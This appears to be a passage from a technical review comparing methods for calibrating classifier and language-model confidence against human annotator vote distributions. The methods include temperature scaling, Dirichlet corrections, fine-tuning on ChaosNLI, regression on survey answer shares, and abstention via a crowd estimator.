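| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 18.72 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 17.04 | 7.47 | 6.32 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 22.25 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |
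| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 24.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 7.36 |

Only CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real annotators. The other two datasets contain images of skin conditions, and the researchers simulated nine annotators per image for one and five for the other. For ISIC 2019, they based the simulation on how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another. Two images with the same diagnosis therefore have the same expected votes, even if one is much clearer. These results can show whether the overall level of confidence is right, but not whether confidence is lowest on the images that doctors find hardest to agree on.

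The labels used to fit the correction mattered more than its flexibility. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same Dirichlet correction to majority labels, its error for RoBERTa on ChaosNLI was 11.55%, slightly higher than the error of a single temperature fitted to those labels.

Label-smooth scaling did well for a method with no information about how people voted, but it relies on the model's doubt about the majority label happening to match human disagreement. That match isn't guaranteed, because the doubt comes partly from the model's own mistakes. For the ViT model on ISIC 2019, the method set the temperature to 3.98, while the best fit to the simulated votes was 2.68, and most of the error remained.

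A low ECE against random annotators can also hide poor predictions for individual items. Tao and colleagues tried a correction that replaces each confidence level with the average agreement at that level. It had the lowest ECE in six of the eight settings, but its Brier score was worse than ordinary temperature scaling's in three of the four settings with real annotators. Dirichlet-Soft's Brier score was the best or within 0.001 of the best in all eight settings.

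### Why one vote per item can be enough

On CIFAR-10H, a temperature fitted to one random vote per item averaged 3.17 over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.04, almost the same as the 3.18 fitted to full label distributions.

The two targets have the same expected loss, as they do in training. A single vote is a very noisy estimate of one image's label distribution, but the noise averages out because the temperature is a single number fitted to 5,000 images. Unlike a large network, it also cannot memorise individual votes. About 250 images were enough for a stable result.

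The vote has to come from a randomly chosen annotator. A dataset built from five votes per item lacks the information this method needs if it includes only the majority label. Collecting more votes doesn't help if the developer keeps only that label. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the error of ordinary temperature scaling rose with the number of votes per image, because majority labels from larger groups hide more of the disagreement.

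The earlier *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) found that this kind of correction needs few items. When RoBERTa-Large's temperature was fitted on 100 ChaosNLI items with 100 votes each, its KL divergence from the human votes on the MNLI part fell from 0.802 to 0.187. Fitting on only 10 such items gave 0.194, and fitting on the majority labels of the 100 items instead of their votes gave 0.370.

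### What a single temperature cannot repair

Fitting the temperature directly on the test items gave the same KL divergence as Zhou and colleagues' result, 0.187, so more votes would not have helped. A second panel of people had a divergence of 0.038. The remaining error comes from having only one number to adjust, the temperature.

Suppose a model's scores for two labels differ by the same amount on two items, but people split 95-5 on one item and 50-50 on the other. The model will have the same confidence on both items at any temperature. The best compromise is 72.5%, which is 22.5 percentage points too low for the first item and 22.5 too high for the second. If the score gaps differ, adjusting the temperature changes the confidences but, with two labels, doesn't change which item has the higher confidence.

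A hate speech test in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of this limit. In a two-label task, the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.781 both before and after temperature scaling. A system that sends its least confident predictions to a person would therefore send the same ones either way.

With three labels, a higher temperature can also give probability to an answer that almost nobody chose. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the first text says that a professor began her career as a clerk to a federal judge, and the second says that her career benefited from the clerkship. In that example, 33% of people chose entailment, 66% neutral and 1% contradiction. The corrected model gave 31%, 59% and 10%. It was close on the two plausible labels, but there was no reason to expect 10% of people to choose contradiction.

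Dirichlet-Soft can change the order to some extent. With two labels, it can learn that people dispute one of the model's answers more often than the other, and lower the model's confidence whenever the model gives that answer. But it uses only the model's raw scores, so two items with identical scores get identical predictions.

### Fine-tuning on a few items with many votes

Further training can use the text or image itself, so it can separate items that the original model scored alike. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, tested further training while keeping the total number of labels fixed. They left 10,000 single-label items out of RoBERTa's training data, then fine-tuned the trained model on 1,000 ChaosNLI items with ten votes each. They tested it on 500 other items from each part of ChaosNLI.

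The table compares their results with those of Zhou and colleagues. All the figures are KL divergences from the human votes.

| Study and correction | SNLI part | MNLI part |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, no correction | 0.548 | 0.799 |
| Zhang and colleagues, temperature | 0.281 | 0.324 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning | 0.203 | 0.179 |
| Zhou and colleagues, no correction | 0.466 | 0.802 |
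| Zhou and colleagues, temperature | 0.173 | 0.187 |

In the first study, fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling. But Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature to match the average entropy of the human votes, not to minimise the distance from them, and they report that more smoothing would have improved the result. Zhou and colleagues minimised the distance directly, and their temperature scaling did about as well as Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues used different test items and probably a larger model, but it suggests that fine-tuning's advantage in level is much smaller than it appears from the first study alone.

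Fine-tuning changed some of the model's top answers, which adjusting a temperature cannot do. Accuracy against the new majority labels rose from 71% to 74% on the SNLI part and from 60% to 69% on the MNLI part. Smoothing had left the model unsure about every item, but after fine-tuning its entropies ranged from low to high in roughly the same proportions as those of the human votes.

Kohli found a higher entropy correlation after training on ChaosNLI's label distributions. This is better evidence than matching proportions that fine-tuning can improve how a model ranks items by uncertainty, because proportions can match even when the model is unsure about the wrong items. In both studies, the training and test items came from the same unusually contested dataset, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary data.

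Zhang and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 labels per item while keeping the total constant, and found little difference. The total did matter. With only 15,000 labels, fine-tuning still improved KL divergence, but on the SNLI part it worsened JSD from 0.264 to 0.293.

### Correcting a language model's answer distributions

Developers often can't fine-tune a commercial language model or see its raw scores, but they can correct the distributions it produces. Kambhatla and colleagues took the share that a model assigned to each survey answer and trained a regression to predict the share of people who gave that answer. They then rescaled the corrected shares so that they added up to one.

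The tests covered 15 models, three surveys and three ways of obtaining a model's answer distribution: asking for the shares, sampling repeated answers and rewording the question. The correction brought the distributions closer to people's in 94.8% of settings. The average gain was 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is an exact match. Between one and ten survey questions with known human answers were usually enough to train the correction. On two of the surveys, it helped the post-trained versions of OLMo-2 more than the base version.

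The correction also worked on surveys it was not trained on. When the researchers trained it on two of the three surveys and applied it to the third, it improved 92.8% of settings on OpinionQA, 90.6% on the World Values Survey and 85.5% on the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey about science and health.

Much of this success may come from flattening distributions that were too concentrated, which requires little knowledge of the questions. The World Values Survey results suggest this. For four models, all three ways of obtaining a distribution scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their earlier scores were between 43 and 76. The regression had probably stopped using the models' answers. If it predicts the same share for every answer, the rescaled result is an even split.

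Correction helped little where the original distributions were already good. Claude 3.5's stated shares on OpinionQA scored 91.7 both before and after. On the Wellcome survey, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

The correction has limited power to change which questions look contested. In its linear versions, a model's share s for one of K answers becomes

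corrected share = (a + b × s) / (K × a + b)

where a and b are the fitted numbers. If b is positive and no corrected share is negative, questions with the same number of answers keep their order of confidence. The researchers also allowed random forests, which can change the order, but they measured only the distance from people's answers.

Other evidence suggests that a few examples may not be enough. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that linearly rescaling language models' ratings was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, because the 95% interval for its effect included zero. Including the same items in the prompt worked better. Kambhatla and colleagues instead found that five examples in the prompt helped less consistently than the regression. Each of their examples is a distribution of answers from many survey respondents, which carries more information than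 a single rated item.

### Abstaining instead of correcting

A system can also leave the model's probabilities alone and decline to answer when they look wrong for the item. Khurana and colleagues add a small network, the crowd estimator, which predicts how people would vote. The system then computes

score = distance between the model's and the predicted human distribution + entropy of the model's distribution

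and abstains when the score is above a threshold. A model that is certain about an item on which the crowd is predicted to split will have a large distance. The entropy term catches items on which the model and the predicted crowd are both unsure.

Khurana and colleagues trained the crowd estimator on ChaosNLI votes and tested it on 312 other items. A system that used only the model's confidence could answer 8% of the items at 90% accuracy against the majority label. With the crowd estimator and total variation distance, it could answer 36%. At 80% accuracy, the shares were 62% and 76%.

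The researchers had no hate-speech dataset with many votes per post, so they modelled individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. On posts similar to the training data, this method did no better than plain confidence, and with either one the system could answer about 69 to 70% of posts at 90% accuracy. The method did better on three unfamiliar datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, the probability that the system ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose from 0.56 to 0.82. But the researchers chose the best-performing group of annotators for each of these datasets, so a developer without test labels should expect a smaller improvement.

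The gain on ChaosNLI can't be credited entirely to predicting disagreement. The base model was trained on ordinary labels, while the estimator was trained on the votes of 100 people on similar items. The estimator may therefore have detected some of the model's wrong answers on items where people largely agreed. It also needs many more labels than a temperature does, at about 100 votes per item.

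*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) more directly predicts whether annotators will disagree about which values support an argument, without modelling particular people or groups. Researchers have also let language models abstain when judging other models' answers. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) cites several such systems, including one by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) that decides when to trust a judge and when to escalate, with guarantees of agreement with people.
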